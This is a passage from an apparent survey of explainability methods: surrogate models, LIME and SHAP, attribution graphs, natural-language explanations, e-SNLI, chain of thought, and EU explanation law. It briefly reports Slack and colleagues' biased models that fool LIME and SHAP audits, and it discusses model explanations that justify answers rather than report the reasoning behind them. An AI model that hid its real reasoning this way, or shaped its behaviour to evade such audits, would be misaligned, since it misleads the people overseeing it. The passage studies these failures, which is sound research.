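Length is one reason to doubt that they are. With ten features the sum has 55 terms, and with the pneumonia network's 46 it would have 1,081. Crabbe and colleagues shorten it by adding one term at a time. Each term is a G-function of a weighted sum of all the features, chosen to fit what the earlier terms left unexplained, and the program stops when the match is close enough. They imitated neural networks and support vector machines on five small datasets, with five runs for each combination of model type and dataset. Three terms or fewer were enough in 48 of the 50 runs. The average R² against the target model was above 0.95 in nine of the ten combinations and 0.90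 in the other.

The terms can still be unreadable. In one of the wine formulas, neither of the two functions seemed to reduce to anything familiar, so Crabbe and colleagues approximated the formula around one wine with a simple polynomial. The polynomial gave the largest weights to alcohol, sulphates and pH, and also showed which features interacted. LIME also picked out those three, along with two measures of sulphur dioxide. Nobody knows the network's true reasons, so the comparison can't show which explanation was right. The polynomial is also a local explanation, so it loses much of the advantage of a global formula.

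Abroshan and colleagues think this will nearly always happen, because gradient descent almost never stops at values for which a G-function has a simple form. They use five familiar kinds of function: cubic polynomials, exponentials, sines, logarithms and a simple fraction. Their program starts from random equations, fits the numbers in each by gradient descent, keeps the best equations, and mixes and alters them to produce the next generation. It can also penalise each connection in an equation to favour shorter equations. They report more accurate results than those of the earlier metamodels. The reader gets a formula in recognisable terms only if the list included the right kinds of function.

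### The objection that an imitation must be wrong somewhere

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who favours models that are readable from the start, objected in 2019 that if a surrogate matched the network on every input, people could use it instead of the network. A surrogate that doesn't match is wrong about some inputs, and a reader usually can't tell which. The tree that ignores asthma, for example, would be wrong about patients with asthma, for whom the network was dangerous.

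The results of Crabbe and colleagues support the first half of this argument. Their formulas predicted the true outcomes almost as well as the models they imitated. In the worst of the ten combinations, R² fell from 0.68 to 0.62. For small tables of numbers like these, someone who has such a formula may not need the network. For photos or long texts, a formula or tree small enough to read rarely predicts nearly as well as a large network.

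Madsen and colleagues defend post-hoc methods on practical grounds. Readable models often have to be designed for a specific task, and industry rarely builds them, while a post-hoc method can be adapted to many models. These are reasons to want surrogates to work, but they don't show that any particular surrogate describes the network correctly.

There is a better reply for local surrogates, because a patient who asks about one prediction doesn't need a model that is right about everyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that no explanation can be fully faithful unless it describes the whole model, and ask only that it match the model's behaviour near the input. They also suggest measuring this fidelity on the altered copies and showing it to the user. A reader who saw an R² of 0.74 would know not to rely on the linear fit for the film review.

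This reply only partly answers the objection. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* warns that even a local linear fit can be very different from the network. A high score isn't conclusive either, because it is measured on altered copies of the input, and a network may treat a photo with grey patches differently from any real photo. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that someone can deliberately build a biased model for which LIME and SHAP give harmless-looking explanations. LIME is therefore more useful to developers looking for faults in their own model than to an auditor who has reason to distrust the developer.

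### Attribution graphs and a test on the original model

Researchers can avoid relying on fidelity alone by using the surrogate to form a hypothesis and then testing it on the original model. Attribution graphs, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic developed in 2025, work this way. They trace influence between features inside the model, unlike the method of the same name that traces influence between tokens.

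The surrogate is a replacement model called a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder. It learns to imitate a language model's computations, and its design makes its separate components visible. For a given prompt, researchers can draw a graph showing which internal features contributed to other features and to the answer.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an example by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model answered "Austin". In the graph, a feature associated with Texas became active before the answer, which suggested that the model first identified the state and then its capital. But the model might instead have associated Dallas directly with Austin. To test this, the researchers replaced the Texas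 feature in the original model with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

This is better evidence than a close match between outputs, because the test could have failed. If the Texas feature had existed only in the replacement model, or had played no role in the answer, changing it would probably not have produced the capital of California.

Šekrst and Geld call it the best standard available, but they point out that the explanation still depends partly on the surrogate. The features that the researchers changed came from the transcoder, even though the original model produced the answer. The swap also tests only one step in the graph, for one prompt. Each graph takes so much human work that researchers can check only a tiny fraction of a widely used model's answers this way.

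## The argument for explaining predictions in natural language

Someone who reads a graph, a tree or a list of scores usually has to put it into words before telling anyone else what it shows. A model that could write those words itself would save them the trouble. Camburu made the case for such models in 2020, and Feldhus and Kopf add that free text has greater expressive power, especially for tasks that depend on unstated knowledge. Their reasons amount to an argument with four premises:

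1. Sentences can express reasons that other kinds of explanation cannot, such as an order of precedence, an exception, an absent fact or a piece of background knowledge.
2. People can read sentences without training.
3. People can write explanations in large numbers, so models can learn from them.
4. A written explanation can be true of the model.

The conclusion is that models should explain themselves in words.

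The conclusion doesn't quite follow. Premises 1 to 3 are about sentences in general, so they support written explanations from any source, including a developer who has studied the model. Premise 4 is only that a written explanation *can* be true, but a doctor needs either the model's sentences to be true most of the time or a way of telling when they are false.

### What a sentence can express

The toy review scorer is a fair test of premise 1 because we know its four rules. The table shows the Shapley values for three reviews next to a sentence about each review.

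| Review | Shapley values | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "The movie was good, it was actually nice." | "nice" 0.4, "good" 0.3 | "Nice" gives a score of 0.7, and the scorer ignores "good" when "nice" is present. |
| "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good." | "good" 0.417, "nice" 0.367, "very" 0.117 | "Very good" gives a score of 0.9, and the scorer looks for it before it looks for "nice". |
| "The movie was long." | 0 for every word | The score is 0 because the review contains none of "very good", "nice" and "good". |

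The three sentences express things that no set of numbers assigned to the words in each review could express. The sentence about the second review states the rule of precedence, so a reader can work out that "nice" had no effect on this score, whereas the list gives "nice" about three times the value of "very". The sentence about the first review states an exception, and the one about the third names phrases that are not in the review.

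Premise 1 is weaker against surrogate models. A small decision tree that checks for "very good", then "nice", then "good" expresses the same precedence and exceptions, and for every review at once. Sentences have a clearer advantage when the reason involves something outside the model's inputs. A doctor could learn what is wrong with a prediction from "The network predicts a low risk for asthmatics because the hospitals sent them to intensive care", and no tree built from the 46 findings could include that reason. But the pneumonia network had no information about intensive care either, so only a writer who knew about the hospitals could supply the reason.

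A sentence can also claim more than its writer can know. A program that returned the highest score it found would give the same outputs, but the words "looks for it before" would be false of it. Only someone who has read the code can tell which program produced the 0.9.

### Vague amounts and false reasons

Sentences are often vague about amounts. "'Nice' contributed more than 'good'" is true of the values 0.4 and 0.3, but would also be true of 0.69 and 0.01. A sentence can include the numbers for two or three features, but one with a number for each of the pneumonia network's 46 findings would be harder to read than a table. A writer will leave most of them out, and the reader won't know how much the missing ones mattered. It seems better to use both forms, with sentences for rules and exceptions and a table for amounts. Camburu describes a model by Park and colleagues (2018) that produces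 both a feature-based explanation and a written one for the same prediction. Training the model on the two kinds of explanation together improved both.

A more serious objection is that natural language can express false reasons as well as true ones. A list of scores can only divide the output among the parts of the input, whereas a sentence can name any cause. A false explanation such as "The score is 0.7 because the reviewer sounds sincere" is as easy to write as a true one, and some readers will find it more convincing.

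Scores can mislead too. For the beer scorer that rates only smell, the word "Tastes" had twice the Shapley value of "peculiar", the word that determined the score. A definite sentence can also be tested. If the scorer ignores "good" when "nice" is present, deleting "good" from the first review should leave the score at 0.7, and it does. Camburu looks for contradictions between a model's explanations. If a model writes that a picture shows a dog, and elsewhere that the same picture shows none, its explanations, its reasoning or both are faulty.

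These replies show that people can catch some false sentences, but not that false sentences are rare. Some sentences, such as "the reviewer sounds sincere", are too vague for any simple test. An important difference between the two forms also remains, because an attribution method has to run the model to get its scores, while a writer can produce a reason for a prediction without running it.

### What would count as evidence for the other premises

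Premise 2 needs to be tested, even though it looks obvious. Shapley values are harder to read than sentences, and Camburu suspects that people may just look at their signs and relative sizes. A test would give some people the information as sentences and others the same information as a chart, then ask both groups questions about the model that have known answers. Ratings of how clear the text is would not be enough. The main doubt is that a person can understand every word of an explanation and still misunderstand the model, and well-written text may make that harder to notice.

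In support of premise 3, Camburu argues that free text is the easiest explanation for people to give, since they don't have to learn a formal notation. Developers might also extract explanations from existing text. She draws a comparison with teaching, where students learn from explanations as well as from examples with the right answers. An earlier elementary science collection had only 1,680 question-explanation pairs, but she gathered about 570,000 explanations for a dataset called e-SNLI, so people can write them in large numbers.

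Testing whether models benefit from explanations requires a separate comparison, on new cases, between two models that differ only in whether their training included explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg also worry that training on human explanations rewards a model for giving human reasons, whether or not the model used them. To the extent that it does, premise 3 works against premise 4.

Premise 4 is demanding under Camburu's definition, by which a written explanation is faithful if the model reached its prediction using only the argument in the explanation, in whatever form the network encodes it. Evidence for this would have to come from experiments that alter the stated reason, in the input or inside the network, and test whether the prediction changes as the explanation implies. Altering something the explanation leaves out should make little difference.

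The main doubt is whether models meet this standard. Feldhus and Kopf conclude that explanations by large language models are more plausible than other kinds but are not guaranteed to be faithful. They add that the text is highly sensitive to the prompt and to which model writes it. Camburu worries that a biased model may carry the same bias into its explanation of itself. She suggests comparing that explanation with the output of a post-hoc method, which may be less prone to the bias but may be unfaithful in other ways.

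### Words from the model and words about its scores

The argument concerns models that explain their own decisions. Camburu cites a self-driving system that controls the car and explains each manoeuvre in words, for example that the car is returning to the left lane because a school bus ahead is stopping. Because the same system makes the decision and writes the explanation, the explanation could in principle draw on the computation behind the decision.

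Many written explanations come from a separate language model, which turns the output of a method such as SHAP into prose without access to the target model's internals. Such an explanation can be wrong because the scores misrepresent the model or because the prose misrepresents the scores. Errors in the prose are fairly easy to find by comparing it with the scores. This is an advantage over a model's own account of its prediction, because there is usually nothing to check that account against.

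But prose that accurately reports the scores explains no more than the scores do. For the review that contains both "nice" and "very good", a careful writer with the Shapley values would write something like "The score is 0.9 mainly because of 'good' and 'nice', with a smaller contribution from 'very'." This matches the values exactly but gives the wrong reason, because the scorer never reached its rule for "nice". The scores don't include the order of the rules, so the writer can't report it. Such prose therefore loses most of what made sentences attractive in premise 1.

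### Systems that turn scores into prose

Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*, concentrate on getting the prose right. Their system has two parts, both of which use the language model GPT-4o. The Narrator receives the features with the largest SHAP scores, the value of each feature and a short description of what the target model predicts. For example, if a living area of 2,090 square feet has a score of 16,382.07, the Narrator might write that it increases the predicted house price by about $16,400. The Grader then marks the text on four criteria:

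- accuracy, which is whether the text agrees with the scores;
- completeness, which is whether it mentions every feature, its value and the direction of its effect;
- fluency, which is how closely it matches the style of sample texts;
- conciseness, which depends on the number of words per feature.

An application can hide any text with a low mark and show the ordinary chart instead.

Zytek and colleagues generated 2,197 texts about predictions of house prices, students' exam results, mushroom toxicity and PDF file safety. They varied the number of sample texts in the Narrator's prompt. Some samples came from people, and others were Narrator texts that had already received high marks. The table gives average marks out of 4.

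| Samples in the prompt | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 |
| One by a person | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.62 | 3.75 |
| Five by a person | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 |
| One by a person, three generated | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 |

GPT-4o was therefore very good at copying scores into sentences, but less accurate when it also had to write in a style that people might want to read. Some of the lost marks were the Grader's mistakes. For example, the Grader rejected a text that correctly reported the scores for a mushroom, perhaps because the model tends to give cautious answers about poison. Its accuracy marks matched human marks on 96 per cent of 50 test texts, but the researchers had adjusted its instructions using those same texts, so agreement may be lower on new ones.

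One set of texts about PDF files scored zero for accuracy. The samples for this set used comparative words such as "larger", which the Grader couldn't check without information about other files. Zytek and colleagues suggest supplying that information. The Narrator lacked it too, so it was guessing when it called a file large. People make similar additions. One of the samples says that male students tend to be more likely to fail, but the scores for a single student can't support a claim about students in general.

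*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) introduced *XAIstories*, a system that gives the language model more freedom in writing the explanation. It sends GPT-4 the SHAP scores and asks for a "plausible, fluent story" about why the target model could have made its prediction. The story must use the largest scores, take no more than eight sentences and end with a summary, partly because a short text with a summary can be more persuasive. The target models in these tests were random forests, which combine many decision trees, rather than neural networks.

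Members of the public found the stories convincing in 93.2 per cent of cases. They had not seen the SHAP scores, so they couldn't have noticed if a story misreported them. Data scientists who saw the scores were convinced in 77.8 per cent of cases, and five of them objected that the stories contained assumptions that might be wrong. One published story, about a refused loan, wrongly places the applicant in "their own house", although the data list the housing as rented.

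Martens and colleagues also used GPT-4 to write stories about misclassified photos. They blurred one object at a time until the classifier's label changed, then told GPT-4 which object had made the difference. In one example, a classifier had labelled a lighthouse as a missile, and blurring a cloud changed the label. GPT-4 suggested that the cloud might resemble the trail of a missile launch. The test shows that the cloud affected the label, but the explanation about the trail is speculation. People rated such stories at least as convincing as their own explanations in 75.4 per cent of cases. The figure was still 66.8 per cent when GPT-4 was given only the contents of the photo and the classifier's label, which suggests that a story can convince people with almost no evidence about the model.

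Better evidence for premise 2 comes from a test in which 68 people acted as bank employees and answered questions about credit decisions, sometimes with a story and sometimes with a SHAP chart.

| Task | Correct with story | Correct with chart |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Say how a change in two features would affect the decision | 64.7% | 48.5% |
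| Choose the statement that matches the story or chart | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Make a lending decision (correct if it matches the model's) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. The first is large, but the stories end with a summary, which must have made a summary easier to choose. On this evidence, prose helps people take in the information in the scores, but the results don't show that they understand the model better. Their own lending decisions matched the model's no more often than before.

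*Enhancing the Interpretability of SHAP Values Using Large Language Models* (2024) takes much the same approach, prompting a model such as GPT-4 to put SHAP values into everyday language. All these systems have the same limits as the scores they describe. A sentence such as "the living area adds $16,400" rarely includes the baseline, so the reader doesn't know what the amount is added to. It also suggests that a smaller house would be cheaper by a similar amount, but Bilodeau and colleagues proved that Shapley values can't guarantee an answer to that kind of question. A chart has the same fault, but the word "because" in a written explanation makes it easier to overlook.

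### The legal right to an explanation

European law gives companies another reason to explain decisions in terms that ordinary people can follow. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), a press release on case C-203/22, explains what this right requires. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's credit as too poor. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to explain the assessment. Another court then asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do in practice.

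According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, the Administrative Court of Vienna held that the customer should receive, among other things, the mathematical formula behind the score. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that handing over an algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that paragraph 59 of the judgment rejects a detailed description of every step for the same reason. The company must instead describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. The Court of Justice suggests telling the customer how far the result would have changed with different data. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give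 the information to a court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

The ruling supports plain language but doesn't require prose. A small table of results for different incomes might satisfy its suggestion to show how different data would have changed the result. The words "actually applied" also seem to exclude plausible reasons that the system didn't use. A paragraph written from SHAP scores could fail on that point, and it wouldn't tell the customer the effect of different data, which running the system again with that data would show.

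The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made using AI. According to the official text on the AI Act Service Desk's page *Article 86*, the right covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system in most of the areas listed in the Act's Annex III. National Law Review names employment, education and credit assessment among these areas. People can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and they believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which is less than an account of how the model computed its output. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer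 organisation BEUC, argues that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

As of October 2026, it is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, an amending law called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III until 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the requirements for those systems, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Omnibus left the Act's general starting date unchanged, except for provisions with their own dates. On that reading, the right has applied since August. But it covers only high-risk systems, and a company could argue that no system in Annex III counts as high-risk until the postponed rules take effect.

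## How models are trained or prompted to write explanations

Until about 2020, researchers who wanted a model to explain itself in words usually trained it on explanations that people had written. Since then, they have increasingly prompted a general language model for an explanation. Neither method directly rewards the model for describing its own computation accurately, although some researchers now also train for this faithfulness.

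### Early systems for images and driving

In *Generating Visual Explanations* (2016), Hendricks, Akata and colleagues described what they believed was the first system to justify an image network's predictions in sentences. It names the species of a bird in a photo and gives a reason, such as that the bird is a western grebe because it has a long white neck, a pointy yellow beak and a red eye. An ordinary caption for the grebe might describe a large bird with a white neck and a black back, which could also describe an albatross.

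The training data contained 11,788 photos of 200 species, with five sentences for each photo. The people who wrote the sentences were describing the birds, not explaining why each one belonged to its species. The text generator receives the photo's features from a bird classifier, together with the predicted species, and training minimises

relevance loss − λ × expected reward

The relevance loss is high when the generator gives a low probability to the words that a person wrote about the photo. For the reward, the generator writes a sentence, and a separate network predicts the species from that sentence alone. The reward is the probability that this network gives to the correct species, so a sentence that mentions the red eye gets a higher reward than one that mentions only a white neck. The separate network identified the correct species from only 22 per cent of human sentences, but with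 200 species to choose from, this was enough to guide the training.

Hendricks and colleagues distinguish justification, which describes what in the photo fits the prediction, from introspection, which describes how the network reached it. Their system produces only justifications. A sentence about the red eye would earn the same reward even if the bird classifier had relied on the water in the background. The generator is also given the predicted species, so it might mention a red eye just because grebes usually have one. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) describes a check for this second fault. It splits the explanation into phrases, such as "red eye", and uses another model to look for each phrase in the photo. An explanation that passes describes the bird correctly, but the classifier may not have used the features it mentions.

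Dong Huk Park and colleagues built PJ-X, a model that pairs a written explanation with a feature-based one. They collected explanations for two tasks, answering questions about pictures and recognising activities. With each sentence, PJ-X outputs a map of the image regions it attended to, so a reader can see which object the sentence is about. But the map consists of attention weights, which do not reliably show what drives a prediction.

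Jinkyu Kim and colleagues (2018) built the driving system that cited a school bus to explain a lane change. They made the text generator attend to the same parts of the road scene as the network that controls the car. This connects the words to the decision more closely than in the bird system, but the generator can attend to the same bus as the controller and still give the wrong reason.

### The e-SNLI dataset

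*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added written explanations to SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis, and the task is to label the pair "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the two conflict, and "neutral" otherwise. The premises are image captions, and paid workers wrote a hypothesis for each of the three labels, according to *NILE* (2020), which introduces a later model trained on the e-SNLI explanations.

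In one pair, the premise is that a man in an orange vest is leaning over a pickup truck, and the hypothesis is "A man is touching a truck." The label is entailment, and the explanation is "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it." Strictly speaking, a man can lean over a truck without touching it, but the labels and explanations follow common sense rather than logic.

Camburu and colleagues chose sentences over highlighted words because highlights can't show the direction of a relation. If a model highlights "person", "woman", "mountain" and "outdoors", a reader can't tell whether it has learned that a woman is a person or that a person is a woman, or whether it has paired "mountain" with "outdoors".

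The researchers collected the explanations on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The 6,325 workers saw each pair with its correct label and worked in two steps:

1. They highlighted the words that mattered for the label. For a contradiction, they had to mark at least one word in each sentence. For a neutral pair, they could mark words only in the hypothesis, because people tended to look for details of the premise that the hypothesis left out, which is the wrong way round.
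2. They wrote an explanation that used at least half of the highlighted words. It also had to contain other words, since an explanation needs to connect the highlighted ones.

The web page rejected explanations that had fewer than three tokens or copied either sentence. Some workers still used formulas such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", which fit any neutral pair and explain nothing. Camburu and colleagues listed these formulas, used a program to find every explanation that differed from one of them by fewer than ten characters, and collected replacements for these explanations, which made up 11 per cent of the dataset. *NILE* also leaves out training explanations that contain the whole premise or hypothesis, which leaves about 532,000.

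The researchers checked 1,000 explanations and found errors in 19.5 per cent of those for entailment, 7.3 per cent of those for neutral pairs and 9.4 per cent of those for contradictions. They report a total error rate of 9.6 per cent, which looks too low because the three labels are about equally common and their error rates average 12 per cent. Entailment was the hardest to explain because a full explanation has to cover every new part of the hypothesis, and workers often stopped after one.

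The workers could see the correct label when they wrote their explanations. Even the human explanations therefore justify a given answer rather than describe how someone reached it, and a model that imitates them learns to do the same.

### Two designs: predict then explain, and explain then predict

Camburu used this dataset to compare two ways of building a self-explaining model. The predict-then-explain model works as follows:

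1. An encoder turns the premise into a list of 4,096 numbers, u, and the hypothesis into another, v.
2. The model joins u, v, their differences |u − v| and their products u × v, taken number by number, into one long list.
3. A classifier computes the label from this list.
4. A text generator receives the list and the predicted label, and writes the explanation one word at a time.

Training minimises

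α × label loss + (1 − α) × explanation loss

where α balances the two parts. The balance matters because the explanation loss adds up over every word and would otherwise outweigh the label loss. Camburu used α = 0.6, which gave the best label accuracy.

The explain-then-predict model has the same first two steps, but its text generator then writes an explanation without receiving a label. A second network, trained separately, predicts the label from the explanation alone. Camburu built two versions of this model, and in one the generator uses attention over the individual words of both sentences as it writes.

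| Model | Label accuracy | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.0% | none written |
| Predict then explain | 84.0% | 34.7% |
| Explain then predict | 81.6% | 49.8% |
| Explain then predict, with attention | 81.7% | 64.3% |

Adding explanations after the prediction therefore did not reduce accuracy. Computing the label from the explanation lowered it by a little over two percentage points, but the explanations were better. Camburu chose the settings of the predict-then-explain model for label accuracy alone and those of the other models for the quality of their text, so some of the difference between 34.7 and 49.8 per cent may come from that choice and not from the order of the steps.

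The last column is also imprecise. Camburu graded the explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand and counted only those with a correct label, about 80 for the first model, so each percentage could easily be off by ten points. She had to grade by hand because BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap with reference texts, did not distinguish good explanations from bad ones. The model's explanations scored 22.4 against human ones, about the same as human explanations scored against each other (22.5). *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) reports that later papers still compared just 50 to 100 e-SNLI explanations by hand for the same reason.

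Predict then explain guarantees very little about faithfulness. The model computes the label before it writes the first word of the explanation, so the explanation can't influence the label. The generator and the classifier start from the same list of numbers, but the generator gets only the label from the classifier, not the steps that produced it. In later tests, a model of this kind produced contradictory explanations.

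In explain-then-predict, one network writes an explanation and a second predicts the label from that text alone. Changing the text can therefore change the label, and information the text omits can't reach the second network. This advantage is limited to the second step. The method doesn't show why the first network wrote that explanation rather than another.

The second network may also respond to an explanation's wording rather than its argument. It identified the correct label from human explanations 96.8 per cent of the time, but the wording makes this easier, since "implies" is typical of entailment and "doesn't mean" of neutral pairs. The generator could choose a label by some shortcut and convey it through such phrases. In one example, the premise was that three firefighters come out of a subway station, and the hypothesis was that they were putting out a fire inside it. The generator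 wrote that they were "putting out of a subway station" and that this "doesn't imply" a fire. The first half is nonsense, but the label was still correct. In the version without attention, only about half of the explanations that led to correct labels were correct themselves.

The design also requires explanations that indicate the label on their own. "A woman is a person" correctly explains why "A person is in the park" follows from "A woman is in the park", but it also explains why "There is no person in the park" contradicts that same sentence. A network given only the explanation can't determine which label is right. Camburu could use this design because most e-SNLI explanations reveal their label, and she notes that explanations for other tasks may not.

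### From special datasets to general language models

These experiments used small networks, and their results are now outdated. Researchers soon moved to language models already trained on large amounts of text. Nazneen Rajani and colleagues (2019) collected human explanations of answers to commonsense questions in the CoS-E dataset. One question asks what a computer might cause for someone who uses it to talk to their granddaughter, and the answer is "happiness". Rajani's team trained a language model to write an explanation from the question and the possible answers, then gave the explanation and the question to a second model, which chose an answer. The explanations improved its accuracy. But the second model also sees the question, so its answer may not depend on the explanation, as it must in Camburu's explain-then-predict model.

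WT5 (2020), by Sharan Narang and colleagues, still predicts a label before explaining it, but uses the same weights for both steps instead of a separate text generator. It builds on T5, a language model that treats every task as turning one text into another. During training, it learns to write a reason after its label when the input starts with the word "explain". One network can then judge e-SNLI pairs, rate film reviews and explain its answers on both tasks.

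Wiegreffe (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks for and with Natural Language*, compared pipelines that write an explanation and then predict from it with joint T5 models that output a label and an explanation together. The joint models were more accurate and wrote better explanations on every dataset. Camburu had found better explanations when the model explained first, so Wiegreffe's result probably depends partly on her choice of settings, although her models also differ from Camburu's in many other ways. Giving the pipeline's second network the original input along with the explanation sometimes raised its accuracy substantially. In those cases, the explanation alone did not contain enough information to determine the answer.

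A joint model could still compute its label and its explanation separately. Wiegreffe looked for signs of this by adding random noise. In one CoS-E example, the model produced both the correct label and a valid explanation up to a certain level of noise, and neither above it. This is consistent with a shared computation, but enough noise will disrupt anything a network computes.

By 2022, a large language model could write explanations without being trained on an explanation dataset. Wiegreffe prompted GPT-3 with 8 to 24 examples, each with a question, its correct answer and an explanation, followed by a new question and its answer. GPT-3 then explained the new answer. For one SNLI pair, it wrote "A dog cannot carry something while asleep". Wiegreffe then asked people which explanations were acceptable and trained a filter on their judgements to pick the best of several attempts.

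Prompting GPT-3 for explanations and filtering them makes a large dataset such as e-SNLI less necessary, but it moves even further from explaining a prediction. GPT-3 received the answer in the prompt, so it explained why that answer might be right rather than why it had chosen it. The filter selects plausible explanations without checking whether they are faithful to the model's reasoning.

### Reasoning written before the answer

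A language model can also write out its reasoning before its answer, which researchers call chain of thought. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues elicited this reasoning by putting worked solutions in the prompt, and Takeshi Kojima and colleagues did it just by telling the model to think step by step. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) treats chain of thought and natural language explanation as separate forms of explanation.

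Order matters because each new token depends on the earlier ones, so written reasoning can change the answer only if it comes first. A model can also state its answer and then list the steps that supposedly led to it, and the result may look exactly like chain of thought.

In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (August 2026) tested four language models on school mathematics problems. The models solved an average of 24.6 per cent when they answered straight away and 80.9 per cent when they reasoned first. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the reasoning text must have caused some of the improvement.

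On e-SNLI, however, the same instruction barely changed accuracy, which was 59.1 per cent with it and 59.3 per cent without. The reasoning might have corrected some answers and spoiled others, or the models might have chosen most answers from the sentence pair alone and written reasoning to match. The accuracy figures are consistent with both. Chain of thought resembles explain then predict, but the model still receives the question when it answers, so it can ignore its own reasoning, just as Rajani's second model could ignore the explanation.

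### Whether explanations help a model learn

Camburu hoped that training on explanations would improve a model's predictions and make it rely less on shortcuts, which are common in SNLI. Hypotheses containing "sleeping" are usually labelled as contradictions, and those containing "outdoors" as entailments. With cues like these, a network that never sees the premise can predict about 67 per cent of the labels.

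Camburu tested whether such shortcuts also lead to correct explanations. She trained two networks on the hypothesis alone, one to predict the label and the other to write the explanation. On the first 100 test pairs, the first network got 66 labels right, while the second scored less than 7 for its explanations. She concludes that correct explanations are about ten times harder to produce from shortcuts than correct labels. This ratio overstates the difference, because guessing gets a third of the labels right and almost no explanations. A model that sees both sentences could still take its label from a shortcut and write a correct explanation separately.

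She then looked for benefits on other tasks. In one experiment, she used the lists of numbers from the predict-then-explain model's encoder as inputs for ten tasks, such as classifying film reviews and finding paraphrases. The encoder did significantly better than one trained on labels alone on four tasks and worse on one. To check that the benefit didn't come just from learning to write text, she trained another model to reproduce the premise and hypothesis instead of an explanation. That model did worse on six tasks and better on two, so the content of the explanations seems to have helped. But the gains were small, with accuracy at classifying opinions, for example, rising from 88.5 to 88.8 per cent.

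In another experiment, Camburu gave the models sentence pairs from two other datasets without further training.

| Dataset | Accuracy, labels only | Accuracy, with explanations | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICK-E | 53.3% | 53.5% | 30.6% |
| MultiNLI | 57.0% | 57.2% | 1.9% |

The differences in accuracy are no larger than the variation between training runs, and Camburu draws no conclusion from them. The last column, which again covers only pairs with a correct label, is more informative. On MultiNLI, which has more varied and complex text, the model chose the right label more than half the time, but nearly all the explanations it wrote for those labels were wrong, and most were nonsense or off topic. The reasoning in the explanations therefore did not produce the correct labels.

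Dhaini and colleagues asked the same question about prompts. They gave each model six example questions that it had previously got wrong, along with the answers, and measured whether adding an explanation to each example improved the model's answers to new questions. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion and Mistral 7B, all from 2024. The explanations came from people, from the tested model itself, or from GPT-4o-mini or o3-mini acting as an outside explainer. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over the four models and five runs. The last column is for prompts that contained no examples and told the model to reason before answering.

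| Task | Examples only | Own explanations | Human | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions (ECQA) | 79.1 | 75.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 | 78.0 | 75.6 |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 72.4 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 70.1 | 60.8 | 59.1 |
| Spotting sarcasm | 58.7 | 55.6 | none | 80.1 | 81.4 | 75.2 |
| True-or-false logic | 67.1 | 87.7 | none | 90.0 | 91.6 | 80.6 |
| Judging causes in stories | 61.9 | 65.0 | none | 65.0 | 65.4 | 64.8 |
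| School mathematics | 72.4 | 69.0 | none | 76.8 | 76.5 | 80.9 |

Dhaini and colleagues conclude that explanations often help on tasks other than mathematics, but the large gains are all in sarcasm and logic. Human explanations, available for two of the tasks, made little difference or slightly lowered accuracy. On e-SNLI, explanations from o3-mini lowered accuracy by more than 11 points. The test sets had only 168 to 310 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little. The gains were larger for the smaller models, which suggests that the strongest models of 2026 might benefit less.

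Part of the improvement may come from writing explanations rather than reading them, because the prompts with explanations also asked the model to write one with its answer. In the published template for a model's own explanations, each example gives the reasoning before the answer. A model that copied this order would be using chain of thought, which by itself raised accuracy on sarcasm and logic well above the level reached with examples only.

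The content of the explanations matters to some extent. When the researchers swapped explanations between examples of the same task, average accuracy fell by about 4 points for the models' own explanations, 5 for human ones, 6 for those from o3-mini and 10 for those from GPT-4o-mini. Using explanations from a different task lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. The baseline for these comparisons used examples chosen for the measured faithfulness of their explanations, whereas the table used randomly chosen examples.

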